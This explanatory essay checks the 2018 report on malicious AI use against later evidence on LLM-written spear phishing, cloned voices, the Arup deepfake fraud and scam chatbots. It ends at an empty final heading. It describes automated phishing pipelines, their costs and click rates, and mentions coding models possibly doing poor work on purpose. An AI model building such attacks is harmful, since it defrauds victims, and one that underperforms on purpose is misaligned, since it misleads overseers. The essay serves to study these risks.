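# The 2018 "Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" report: its forecasts on automated social engineering and what happened

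## What the report predicted and how it reasoned

In February 2018, twenty-six researchers published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a study of about 100 pages on how criminals, terrorists and governments might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do deliberate harm. The report covers drones, hacking, surveillance and propaganda. It also makes forecasts about fraud and other deception aimed at individuals, several of which are concrete enough to check against later events.

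Social engineering is getting money, information or access by deceiving a person instead of breaking into a machine. Phishing is social engineering through a message that poses as trustworthy to make the recipient click a link, pay a bill or reveal a password. Spear phishing is phishing tailored to one recipient with information the attacker has gathered about them, such as their employer, a colleague's name or a hobby. An email about a "suspended account" sent to a million addresses is ordinary phishing, while an email to one accounts clerk that uses her manager's name and mentions an invoice her firm owes is spear phishing. The email to the clerk takes much longer to write.

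The report grew out of a workshop, "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk chaired it. On the first day, specialists gave talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, and participants then split into groups to discuss threats and possible defences. On the second day, a smaller group voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The workshop appendix mentions no vote on how likely any of the attacks were. Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft and sent it to the participants and some outside experts. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, counted 14 institutions among the authors, including the AI company OpenAI, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and the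 think tank Center for a New American Security. GovAI, an AI governance group then tied to the Future of Humanity Institute, lists the report as one it "incubated and largely prepared".

The authors considered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that was plausible within five years, so their forecasts ran to about February 2023. In *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, the University of Cambridge's press release for the report, co-author Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh spoke of "the next five to ten years". *How to respond to the potential malicious uses of artificial intelligence?* (2019), a piece from Avin's centre, CSER, returned to five years. Five years is the fairer test because the authors set that limit in the report itself.

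### The argument

Brundage and colleagues began their case for expecting more deception with a few general properties of AI systems. They called a system efficient if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a human, and scalable if more computing power or more copies would let it do many more instances of the task. Their example was facial recognition, which an operator can run on many camera feeds for much less than the wages of human watchers. These savings come only after training, and they acknowledged in a note that AI systems in 2018 needed far more data and computation than a person to learn most tasks. They added that AI techniques spread fast, because researchers were reproducing many new algorithms within days or weeks and often published their code.

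The report drew three conclusions from this about attacks that had until then needed skilled human work. Cheap systems that spread easily would let more people afford such attacks. Scalable systems would let existing attackers attack more often. Once each attempt cost less, attackers could also profit from targets that had not been worth the expense before. The report called this the expansion of existing threats, and its leading example was spear phishing. A spear phisher has to pick valuable targets, research their friends and colleagues, and write a message that is plausible in that setting. The labour involved forces a choice between a few good attacks and many poor ones. If software can do part of the research and writing, more people can take up spear phishing, and attackers can send tailored messages in bulk.

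This reasoning does not require a machine that writes better than a skilled con artist, because a mediocre letter sent to ten thousand people can bring in more than an excellent one sent to ten. Brundage made this point in the press release, warning of "AI capabilities that are subhuman but nevertheless much more scalable than human labour".

Brundage and colleagues also thought that automation might draw in people who would otherwise hold back, because leaving the conversation to software makes attackers harder to trace and puts psychological distance between them and their victims. Their evidence was indirect. Military drone operators, who still have to watch their targets and pull the trigger, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, and from this they inferred that greater distance could have a large effect on attackers' psychology. But drone crews are very different from telephone fraudsters,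 about whom they offered no evidence. This is probably the weakest part of the reasoning, and it is also the hardest to test, because crime statistics do not record whether offenders would otherwise have held back.

Voice imitation falls under another of the report's headings, the introduction of new threats, because most people cannot mimic someone else's voice well enough to fool a listener. Speech synthesis was becoming capable of this, and the start-up Lyrebird was already commercialising the technique. According to the report, there was "no obvious reason" why synthetic speech could not become indistinguishable from genuine recordings, without special measures to authenticate them. This argument rests on the absence of an obvious obstacle. It predicts improvement but gives no date beyond the report's general five-year limit.

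The remaining heading is a change in the typical character of attacks. The authors expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to attribute. They also expected more attacks on the weaknesses of AI systems themselves, which has little to do with deceiving people. They inferred that tailored phishing should grow relative to generic phishing.

The predictions under the first and last headings are in some tension. Under the first, attackers who can produce tailored messages cheaply become "less discriminate in their choice of targets". Under the last, they get better at picking out victims with particular traits, such as high net worth, and in one of the report's scenarios criminals use machine learning to estimate a person's wealth and willingness to pay. Both could happen, since attackers could tailor each message closely and still send messages to many more people.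 But either a wave of fraud against ordinary households or one against carefully chosen rich people would then count as a success for the forecast.

### Six claims to check

Put as plain predictions, and so rather more firmly than the original wording, the forecasts about deception come to these:

1. More people will be able to carry out social engineering attacks, including people who do not speak the victim's language.
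2. Attackers will send spear phishing in bulk, and spear phishing will make up a larger share of all phishing.
3. Software will use victims' online information to generate custom emails, links and websites, which will appear to come from real contacts and copy those contacts' writing style.
4. Synthetic voices will become indistinguishable from real recordings and so allow new kinds of impersonation.
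5. Chatbots will win people's trust in long dialogues, and later systems will pose as another person in a video chat.
6. People will prove harder to secure against manipulation than computers against hacking.

A short story illustrates claim 3. Jackie, who manages a security robot, sees an advertisement for a model train sale on Facebook, asks for the brochure and opens it. It carries malicious software that steals her password when she next logs in to the robot's controls. An AI system had inferred from her online profile that model trains would tempt her. A human freelancer then built the attack around that weakness, and the criminals expected to sell the password. Even in this fictional case, AI takes over one step of the fraud, the research on the victim, and people still do much of the rest.

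Claim 6 comes from a later chapter on how the contest between attackers and defenders might settle more than five years ahead, so it has no 2023 deadline. Brundage and colleagues reasoned that defences tend to prevail where the solution is visible, needs little new coordination and suits the incentives of those who must adopt it. Patching a software flaw meets those conditions fairly well. They thought manipulation would be much harder to defend against, and remarked elsewhere in the report that even cybersecurity experts fall for spear phishing.

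### How firm the forecasts were

The six claims differ a good deal in strength. The authors wrote that they "expect" more actors, more frequent attacks and a wider set of targets. They wrote that attacks by people who do not speak the victim's language, and mass spear phishing, "could" or "might" follow. They said convincing chatbots "may" win trust, and they qualified the claim about video chat with "perhaps eventually". They said the scenarios, which include the custom emails and the chatbots, were not "definitive forecasts", because some might prove technically impossible within five years and others might be possible but not happen. They also noted that the co-authors still disagreed on many points.

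OpenAI's statement on the report, *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (Clark, Page and Amodei), likewise presented the report as the start of a discussion. Cambridge's press office went further and said the report forecast "rapid growth in cyber-crime" over the next decade, but it would be unfair to hold the report's authors to the press office's description.

The report did not attach probabilities to its claims, so they can't be scored in the usual way, by checking whether events rated at 70% happened about 70% of the time. We can instead check whether each development arrived, when, and on what scale. For claims that something "could" happen, it also helps to ask separately whether it became possible and whether criminals adopted it, because an experiment can show that something is possible without telling us much about criminal use.

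The forecasts were also conditional, describing what would happen "absent the development of adequate defenses". If fraud losses had stayed flat, the reason could have been better spam filters or the lack of any real threat. A rise in fraud is easier to read as support for the forecasts, but it doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused.

In early 2018, the report described no known, publicly documented attacks that used AI. The public examples were all experiments by security researchers, such as one that sent automated spear phishing over Twitter. The report warned that an email campaign leaves little trace of whether a person, a simple script or an AI system wrote it. So neither a shortage of confirmed cases in the following years nor a flood of fluent phishing emails would by itself show whether the forecasts were right.

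The most confident forecast in "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" was that, across all plausible outcomes, malicious use of AI would grow alongside the use of AI in society generally, much as criminals use electricity and software. This was a safe prediction. But if everybody drafts letters with AI, fraudsters will too, so we learn little from finding AI in a fraud about whether it made the fraud cheaper or more successful.

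Brundage and colleagues cited a survey taken at Black Hat, a security conference, to show that other specialists expected attacks soon. In it, 62% of respondents believed that attackers would use AI within 12 months. The survey is weak evidence, partly because it was small. Cylance's original write-up, *Black Hat Attendees See AI as Double-Edged Sword* (2017), gives the sample as 100 attendees, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of nearly ten percentage points either way. The write-up is also inconsistent about what respondents had agreed to. Its headline finding is that AI "will" feature in attacks in the coming year, but in the body of the text respondents see a "high possibility" that hackers could use it, which is a much weaker claim. The result covers offensive use of AI in general, with no separate figure for phishing or impersonation. Cylance also sold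 AI-based protection against such threats, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosec Pros* pointed out.

### Critics in 2018

Within days, *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), a blog post dated 21 February, criticised the report for not giving probabilities. It points out that security professionals treat risk as probability multiplied by impact, whereas the report relies on the word "plausible" and barely defines it. Without both quantities, nobody can rank the threats or decide which to spend money on. The criticism is fair, and it applies to the forecasts about deception as much as to those about exploding robots. Readers can use the cost argument to work out which way fraud should move if AI gets cheaper and better, but not whether the change will be 5% or tenfold.

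Kenan Malik, a columnist for the *Observer*, doubted that technology was the main worry. In *The Need for an Intelligent Debate About Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the version of his column on his blog Pandaemonium, he described the threats as sharper forms of existing problems. He wrote that Photoshop had been around for 30 years, and that its ubiquity had made the public both better at spotting fake pictures and more sceptical of them. In his view, fake news worked because a divided society was ready to believe it. Malik was writing about political fakes, and his argument applies only partly to fraud. Someone who gets a call in a daughter's voice asking for money has a minute or two and nobody to consult, while thousands of people can examine a doctored picture of a president. Still, his general idea that people adapt to fakery is a serious alternative to claims 4 and 6.

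Ilia Kolochenko, who ran the web security company High-Tech Bridge, disagreed with the report. In Gizmodo's *New Report on Emerging AI Risks Paints a Grim Future*, he said he saw no "substantial risks or revolutions" in the digital sphere from AI for at least five years, because developing AI takes long and expensive investment that criminals generally cannot afford. This challenges the premise that AI spreads easily, and the disagreement depends on whether criminals would have to develop AI themselves or could use what others had built.

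Jack Clark, a co-author of the report, soon described a relevant example, DeepPhish, in his newsletter *Import AI #99* (Clark, 2018). Researchers at the security company Cyxtera trained a model on fraudulent web addresses that had worked in the past so that it could generate new ones to evade AI phishing detectors. Clark called AI an "omni-use technology", since the techniques that catch phishing links can also produce them. An attacker might therefore be able to reuse much of the defenders' development work. But DeepPhish was built by professional researchers, and a criminal would have needed it to be cheaper than the old methods, which were already very cheap.

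## Automated spear phishing: the cost argument and the experiments

The forecast that spear phishing would spread rests on the claim that AI would ease the cost tradeoff between a few good attacks and many poor ones. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), by Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research, had already worked out the economics, and Brundage and colleagues list it among their references.

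### Scale against effectiveness

Herley wanted to explain why only a small fraction of the internet's nearly two billion users seemed to become victims each year, even though many neglected basic precautions. He did so by distinguishing scalable attacks from targeted ones. A scalable attack costs nearly the same however many people it reaches. Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*, a report on Herley's conference talk, gives the example of phishing, where sending ten million emails costs hardly more than sending five million. A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so it reaches far fewer people and has to earn more from each of them. The attacker therefore needs victims who are unusually valuable and visibly so, and few people are. Most people never face most attacks because they aren't worth the individual effort.

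*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft Research paper, gives the example of a dog's name. Knowing it may occasionally let an attacker into the owner's bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Herley (2014), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, later argued that criminals after money must profit on average, so they need either costs that grow more slowly than the number of targets or an efficient way of finding good targets in a large population. AI could in principle supply both, because software that can search the web and summarise what it finds can collect such details about many people at very little cost.

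The argument comes down to a simple rule. A message pays when

*p* × *G* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the message succeeds, *G* is the gain from a success and *c* is the average cost per message. The break-even gain, the least a successful fraud must bring in, is *c* ÷ *p*.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an attacker spends ten minutes on each message at a labor cost of $30 an hour, or $5 a message, while an AI system writes one for $0.03. If one message in 1,000 succeeds in either case, each success must bring in $5,000 to cover the cost of handwritten messages but only $30 to cover automated ones. An attacker writing by hand therefore has to find people with thousands of dollars to steal, while one using AI can profit from almost anyone with a bank account.

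This calculation leaves out the cost of handling replies. Suppose one message in 100 draws a reply, and each reply takes $10 of human labour, because someone has to keep up the story, talk the victim through a payment and move the money. This adds $0.10 to the average cost of a message, which raises the break-even to $130 for automated messages and $5,100 for handwritten ones. Handling replies now makes up more than three-quarters of the automated attacker's costs, and nine in ten replies don't end in a payment. Even if messages were free, the automated break-even would only fall from $130 to $100. Automating the writing saves a lot at first, but any further large saving has to come from automating the conversation.

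### From Twitter to email

The main experiment behind the 2018 forecast came from the security company ZeroFox. *Weaponizing data science for social engineering* (Seymour and Tully, 2016) presented SNAP_R, a neural network that wrote tweets to particular Twitter users on subjects they had recently posted about. Each tweet contained a link. SNAP_R also chose its targets, sorting users by how much they revealed about themselves, how they interacted with followers and whether details such as a job title suggested they were valuable targets. In tests on 90 users, between 30% and 66% fell for the tweets. Seymour and Tully compared this with previously reported rates of 5% to 14% for large phishing campaigns and 45% for manual spear phishing.

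Those comparison figures came from different studies of different people, and SNAP_R had no control group. The software targeted users it had rated as promising, and Seymour and Tully gave no figure for users picked at random. Twitter was also an unusually easy place to try this, because its users were used to broken English and to shortened links that hide their destination. Another researcher had earlier used a simpler technique to generate phishing emails and got 2 responses from 41 messages. SNAP_R showed that software could run the whole process, from choosing a victim to sending the message, but it was weak evidence about how well this would work elsewhere.

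Automated email became convincing only with large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on text to write and converse. In the summer of 2023, a few months after the report's five-year forecast period ended, Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent emails promising a Starbucks gift card to 112 people recruited around a university (*Devising and Detecting Phishing*, 2023). The control group got an existing phishing email. A second group got an email written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and a third got one the researchers designed using the V-Triad, a set of expert rules for making a message look credible and relevant. The fourth group got an email made with both GPT-4 and the V-Triad.

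Click rates were 19% to 28% for the control email, 30% to 44% for GPT-4's, 69% to 79% for the expert-designed one and 43% to 81% for the combination. The lower figure in each range includes everyone in the group, and the higher excludes people who never responded to anything. GPT-4 alone did better than ordinary phishing but much worse than the experts. The emails within each group were nearly identical apart from the recipient's name, so the experiment tested AI's writing more than its ability to research a victim.

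Three years later, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, reported a test of the full process with models from 2024. Their tool, which mainly used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, searched the web for each target, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The profiles were accurate and sufficient in 88% of cases and described the wrong person in 4%. Among the 101 participants, the click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for expert-written emails, 54% for fully automated emails and 56% when a person could correct the AI's work. Most of the human corrections to the text changed only one or a few words.

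For two reasons, these numbers alone do not prove that AI had caught up with human experts.

 

The groups had only about 25 people each, so the true click rate for the automated emails could plausibly be from about 35% to 71%. The experts had also written one broad invitation to a research project, while the AI tailored each email closely to its recipient. And a formatting error displayed the link differently in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Of the people who received those 11, 72% clicked, compared with about 38% of the other 13, so the experts' score might have been lower without the error.

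The largest test of individually tailored phishing emails is *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026). Most earlier studies of AI-written spear phishing did not send the emails. In 2023, Julian Hazell used LLMs to write emails addressed to more than 600 members of the UK Parliament, at a few cents each, but Czybik and colleagues note that he never sent them. The 2026 experiment covered 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its regular phishing training. Given only an email address, the software searched the web, wrote a profile of the employee, invented a plausible sender and composed a message.

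These automated emails went to 3,310 people, and 10.0% clicked. Generic emails had click rates of 3.7% when written by an LLM and 4.1% when written by a person. A phishing researcher who had seven minutes per target and the same information as the software got a 24.2% click rate from 100 emails. The automated emails cost about $0.03 each. These results are close to what "The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" described in 2018, a system worse than a person at the task but far easier to scale.

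Czybik and colleagues probably overstate the effect of personalisation when they conclude that it almost triples the click rate. They could only send tailored emails to people with some public information online, whereas most recipients of the generic emails had none. They also sent generic emails to 600 people who did have public information, and about 5.9% of those who received one clicked. The click rate for the tailored emails was about 1.8 times that. The difference is still much too large to be due to chance, but some of it may come from the subject matter, since the human-written generic email resembled ones that staff had seen in earlier training.

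### Why the click rates differ so much

| Experiment | People | Generic message | Expert-written | AI-written | AI with human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seymour and Tully, 2016 | 90 | – | – | 30–66% | – |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2023 | 112 | 19–28% | 69–79% | 30–44% | 43–81% |
| Heiding and colleagues, 2026 | 101 | 12% | 54% | 54% | 56% |
| Czybik and colleagues, 2026 | 7,741 | 3.7–4.1% | 24.2% | 10.0% | – |

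An AI-written email got 54% in one 2026 study and 10% in the other, mostly, I suspect, because of who received it.

 

The volunteers in both Heiding experiments had agreed to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails in exchange for a $5 gift card. They were therefore expecting unfamiliar messages, and in 2023 they may have mistaken an email about a gift card for their reward. The German employees had not volunteered, and a week before the first email they received a warning that a phishing exercise was coming and that they should delete anything suspicious.

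The software's task was also easier with the volunteers, because they had stated their university and field of work when they signed up. Czybik and colleagues gave their software only each target's email address. They also used small open models, which an attacker could run privately but which are weaker than the commercial models in the other study. All of these models are much weaker than the best ones of late 2026.

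Comparing each AI email with its own control removes some of these differences, but the controls differ too. One was a real Starbucks scam, another was a spam email that the researchers had toned down until it got past filters, and the German university's was a password-reset notice. For a mass campaign against people who have not volunteered, 10% is a much better guide than 54%. Stronger models and recipients who had not been warned would probably raise that figure. Spam filters might lower it, since the university had set its filter to let the test emails through.

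### What a click is worth

None of these experiments followed people past the click to see whether they would be defrauded. Heiding and colleagues tried to estimate the profit from those clicks with a cost model. They assumed that a successful fraud brings in $136, and that between 0.6% and 7.9% of clicks lead to one, with a middle value of 2.35%. They took these percentages from legitimate online marketing because they found no credible figures for fraud. At the middle value, fully automated phishing in the model earned about $66 an hour after deducting an average US wage, while expert-written phishing lost $31 an hour. At the lowest value, even automated phishing lost money at US wages, though it made a profit at the world average wage.

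Building the tool also costs money, about $16,000 by Heiding and colleagues' estimate. An attacker paying world average wages would recover this after about 2,800 targets at the highest conversion rate and 46,000 at the lowest, both small numbers for someone who sends email in bulk.

The model leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this probably makes phishing look too profitable. At the middle value a click is worth about $3.20, so six minutes of follow-up work per click, at the US wage in the model, would wipe out the whole return. This follow-up work was also the largest cost in the worked example above. Frauds that only need the victim to type a password into a website avoid much of it, unlike frauds that need a long conversation.

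Instead of using AI spear phishing, a bulk attacker can also keep sending generic messages at almost no cost. In the German experiment, tailoring 100 emails cost $3 and brought in four or five more clicks than generic emails got from similar people, or roughly $0.66 per extra click. In the Heiding model, a click is worth between $0.82 and $10.74. Combining the two studies gives only a rough comparison, but it suggests that tailoring is profitable, though barely so at the low end of that range.

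### Custom messages, websites and victims

Claim 3 was that custom emails and websites would seem to come from the victim's real contacts, and the experiments support the part about custom emails. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh (2026) generated about 18,000 emails from the public posts of 200 Instagram users and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough. Human raters found the emails less suspicious than real phishing messages from an industry database. But nobody sent the emails to the Instagram users, and most real phishing is generic, so it is easy to beat on personal detail. A typical email also used only one or two facts about the target, and the model invented most of the other names and places in it.

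More information about the target did not make the emails more effective in the German experiment either. Czybik and colleagues divided their targets by the length of the profile the software had compiled. The click rate was 12.7% for people with short profiles, 12.1% for those with medium ones and 6.3% for those with long ones. In the last group, generic emails did nearly as well. Longer profiles led the model to paraphrase and go off topic, so its emails contained fewer concrete details. People with a large public presence may also be more careful. If the pattern holds with better models, cheap spear phishing is a greater danger to ordinary employees than to the prominent people whom spear phishers have traditionally targeted.

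For websites, the best evidence comes from Malloy and Tegawende (2026), in *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents*. They asked 40 AI coding models to copy a website from a picture of it, five times each, under a harmless pretext. No model refused outright. Nine models produced a working site every time, and 16 never did. No model's recorded time exceeded about 15 minutes, and the highest recorded charge was $1.70, although some models ran on a subscription that hid their cost. Only a few models from OpenAI came near the accuracy of the closest copy. Malloy and Tegawende suggested that some of the others may have recognised the danger and done poor work on purpose.

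So someone without programming skills can now have a fake website made in minutes. This falls a little short of the forecast, which was that software would build a site around a particular victim's interests. Malloy and Tegawende did not test their copies on people, and an attacker would still have to put the site online and keep it there.

There is much less evidence on impersonating people the target knows. The German experiment used invented senders, and Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues had their models imitate the target's own style rather than a friend's. The nearest test involved imitating an organisation, which is easier than imitating a particular colleague. In that study of some 9,000 people at a large university, cited by Malloy and Tegawende, AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university worked as well as ones written by communications professionals.

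The 2018 report also predicted that criminals would use machine learning to pick the most profitable victims. SNAP_R is the only one of these experiments in which software chose the targets, and it did not show that this helped. By Herley's argument, choosing targets well matters most when each attempt is expensive. At three cents a message, an attacker may do better to write to everyone and let the victims select themselves by replying.

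### Detection by AI

The same models can also screen incoming mail for phishing. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 381 emails, 363 of them phishing or spam, and asked how suspicious each one was. It caught 97.25% of the malicious emails, including every AI-written one, and raised no false alarms. The emails it missed were all ordinary phishing emails from public collections and a researcher's inbox; it caught 81% of those 53. GPT-4o flagged only 15% of the AI-written emails that had been sent to participants.

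The false-alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate, because the test included only 18 legitimate emails. A filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would still have about a 15% chance of flagging none of the 18. An office worker who gets 100 genuine emails a day would see about ten of them flagged and would soon switch that filter off. Claude also often gave the sender's address as its reason for suspicion, and that clue would be missing if the attacker wrote from a hacked account.

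Even so, the result compares well with that of the commercial filter already in place at the German university, which flagged 1 of Czybik and colleagues' 3,949 emails. Heiding and colleagues estimate that screening with an LLM would cost $3 to $9 per 1,000 emails, which is less per message than the attacker pays to write one. But the defender also has to pay to screen all the genuine mail.

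## Cloned voices, fake video calls and chatbots that win trust

Brundage and colleagues listed voice imitation as a new threat and gave the example of Lyrebird, a Montreal start-up whose system learned a person's voice by comparing recordings with their transcripts. When Lyrebird launched in 2017, Scientific American reported that it could mimic almost any voice and generate thousands of sentences a second. Within days of the release of Brundage and colleagues' report, the newsletter *Import AI* covered research on cloning a voice from a few audio samples (Clark, 2018).

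### How cloning works and what it needs

*The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) outlines the two main parts of a voice-cloning system. An encoder reduces a recording to numbers that capture the voice's characteristics. A decoder then produces new speech with those characteristics, from either typed text or a recording of somebody else talking. Because developers train the system on many speakers, it can copy a voice it was not trained on from very little audio. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) put the amount needed at a few seconds to a few minutes and described that year's progress as dramatic.

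The widely used figure that three seconds of speech gives an "85% voice match" doesn't measure what share of listeners would fall for the clone. In the larger listening tests described below, researchers cloned each voice from about ten seconds to four minutes of speech, which a fraudster could take from a short online video. A smaller experiment with newsreaders' voices used at least an hour of speech for each.

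Voice cloning is also cheap. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024) gives the price of instant cloning from the company ElevenLabs as $5 a month, and mentions a magician who charged $150 to fake President Biden's voice for a robocall. In 2018 Ilia Kolochenko had doubted that criminals could afford to develop AI, but for voices, at least, they could rent it instead.

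### Can listeners tell the difference?

A voice clone has to sound human and sound like the person it imitates, and most experiments test these separately. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of clips to 304 people, without mentioning that some were synthetic, and asked whether the same person was speaking. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener said yes 83% of the time. The figure was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for real clips of two people with similar voices.

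*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) reported lower numbers from a larger test, in which 1,290 listeners compared recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same person 59% of the time. They said the same of two real recordings of one person 69% of the time, and of recordings of two different people 26% of the time. The real recordings came from interviews and podcasts, and people can sound quite different from one interview to the next.

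The two experiments' results are closer on a scale where the similar-sounding stranger scores 0% and the real speaker scores 100%. The clones score about 77% in Tang and Groh's experiment and 81% in Barrington and colleagues'. Clone quality varied a lot, though. About a quarter of Tang and Groh's clones failed to convince a majority of listeners, so a fraudster would benefit from listening to a clone before using it.

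Voice clones are more convincing when listeners only have to judge whether a voice is human. Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found no significant difference in how often listeners judged clones and real voices to be human. Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), in *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, played the same clips to a new group, who classified 54% correctly. These listeners' confidence barely predicted whether they were right.

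| Experiment | Listeners | Clones judged human | Real voices judged human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 39% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues, clones and real voices only | 50 | 58% | 62% |
| Lavan and colleagues, with stock AI voices added | 50 | 70% | 72% |
| Ivory and colleagues | 172 | 49% | 56% |

All the clones in the table came from ElevenLabs' instant cloning service, so the gap between the first row and the others probably comes from differences in the recordings. Lavan and colleagues cloned each voice from about four minutes of speech, then removed background noise and breaths from both the clones and the real voices. Barrington and colleagues used only two short recordings per voice and left those sounds in. The six clips that all their listeners classified correctly were real recordings with audible noise, mouth clicks and "ums". A poor phone line would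 hide some of these clues.

Barrington and colleagues review earlier experiments with older software, in which people were right 70% to 80% of the time. Lavan and colleagues ran their tests in October 2024. Claim 4 has more or less come true for short, clean clips of strangers, perhaps a little after the report's limit of February 2023. It has not quite come true for imitations of a particular person, at least with the systems tested so far.

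### From the laboratory to the telephone

A call to a frightened parent differs from a listening test. People in the human-or-AI tests knew that some of the voices were fake. Ivory and colleagues note that people usually assume a voice is real until something makes them suspicious, so they may detect far fewer clones in ordinary life. But most test clips lasted only a few seconds, and Barrington and colleagues' listeners judged longer clips more accurately. A caller also has to answer questions and may get them wrong.

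*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real scam by using the opening lines of fraudulent calls about banks, taxes and prizes. Its 22 participants correctly judged whether a voice was AI or human only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. But the clips used only two AI voices and two human speakers, so one speaker who sounded stilted could explain much of this result. The AI voices were also stock voices, not clones.

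Parents also know their daughter's voice, but most listeners in the tests did not know the speakers. The evidence on familiar voices is limited. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) found that people often recognised a familiar speaker in a clone, but suggested that familiarity may also make mismatches stand out. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who knew a professor spotted a clone of the professor's voice only 37% of the time.

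Gohsen and colleagues' own experiment comes closest to testing the effect of distraction. They gave 30 people a light memory task while playing them real and cloned newsreader voices, and found that the task did not generally make detection worse. This result is mildly reassuring about divided attention, but it is very little evidence about how fear affects detection.

### Two frauds, five years apart

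In March 2019, the head of a British energy firm took a call from someone who sounded like his boss, the chief executive of the German parent company. According to The Wall Street Journal's *Fraudsters Used AI to Mimic CEO's Voice in Unusual Cybercrime Case* (2019), the caller asked him to send €220,000 to a Hungarian supplier within the hour. The British executive recognised his boss's slight German accent and the melody of his voice. The firm lost the money.

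The story comes from the firm's insurer, Euler Hermes, which did not name the firm. Packet Storm's *Forget email* reports that the insurer believed the caller used commercial voice software, and PaymentsJournal says only that the caller "appears to have used" it. The imitation was good enough for the victim to recognize the voice, but a talented human mimic might have managed that too. This was probably voice cloning, about a year after the report and well before the systems in the listening tests existed.

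The evidence is much firmer for the fraud against Arup, a British engineering company, in early 2024. An employee in Hong Kong received a message about a "confidential transaction" that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video meeting with what looked like the chief financial officer and other colleagues. According to Dezeen, the fraud led to 15 transfers to five bank accounts, totalling HK$200 million (about $25.6 million).

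Arup confirmed in a statement that the fraudsters used "fake voices and images" (Computing, *Deepfake fraud costs engineering giant Arup £20m*). Police told reporters that everyone in the meeting except the victim was fake, and that the fraudsters had worked from video and audio on YouTube. According to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), police also said that the fraudsters had recorded the videos beforehand and that the videos included no dialogue with the victim.

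Claim 5 was that AI systems would "perhaps eventually" pose as another person in a video chat. The Arup fraudsters did not need a system that could converse, because they prepared their video for one viewer, who may not have expected much conversation while taking instructions from a senior executive.

### Chatbots in long conversations

The other part of claim 5 was that chatbots would win people's trust through long dialogues. The obvious place to look is romance-baiting, a scam in which a fraudster befriends or courts a stranger online for weeks and then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Organised gangs run many of these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, often with trafficked workers.

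For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. In one operation of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them through text chat. The rest were managers and specialists, who took over once a victim was ready to pay.

From late 2024 the researchers also asked about AI, and all 34 people interviewed in that period said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. Workers used it to polish their messages, draft replies from the chat history and write in languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Italian. This directly supports the forecast that attackers would no longer need to speak the victim's language. At least three-quarters also described synthetic media such as face-swapping software. Workers used it to disguise themselves live in short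 video calls and "prove" who they were, but they still did the talking themselves.

Gressel and colleagues then tested whether an LLM could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with two partners they believed were human. One was a member of university staff and the other an AI agent built on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Volunteers trusted the AI partner more, by a statistically significant margin, and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, while the humans persuaded 18%.

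That is ten people against four. The difference could be due to chance, depending on how many volunteers agreed to both requests, or to the two partners recommending different apps. The human partners had six hours of training and were chatting as part of their regular jobs, so they were probably less persuasive than a practised fraudster. The trust scores are better evidence than the app result. They show that a model from early 2025 could keep up a false friendship for a week without most people seeing through it, which is roughly what claim 5 described, though not that it could get someone's savings.

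Insiders knew of no gang that used AI to run a scam from start to finish. They all said that senior staff handled the final stage, when the victim pays. That stage is short, and a mistake can waste weeks of work. Cost also held automation back, because trafficked workers were still cheaper than access to the models. That could change quickly if models get cheaper or police close more compounds.

Brundage and colleagues also suggested that criminals would automate their dialogue with ransomware victims, whose files stay locked until someone pays. The insiders' reasoning casts some doubt on this forecast. A ransom negotiation is short and can decide a large payment, so it resembles the final stage of a romance scam more than the weeks of chat before it. A gang would save little labour by automating it and could lose the payment if the software made a mistake.

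### Automated scam calls

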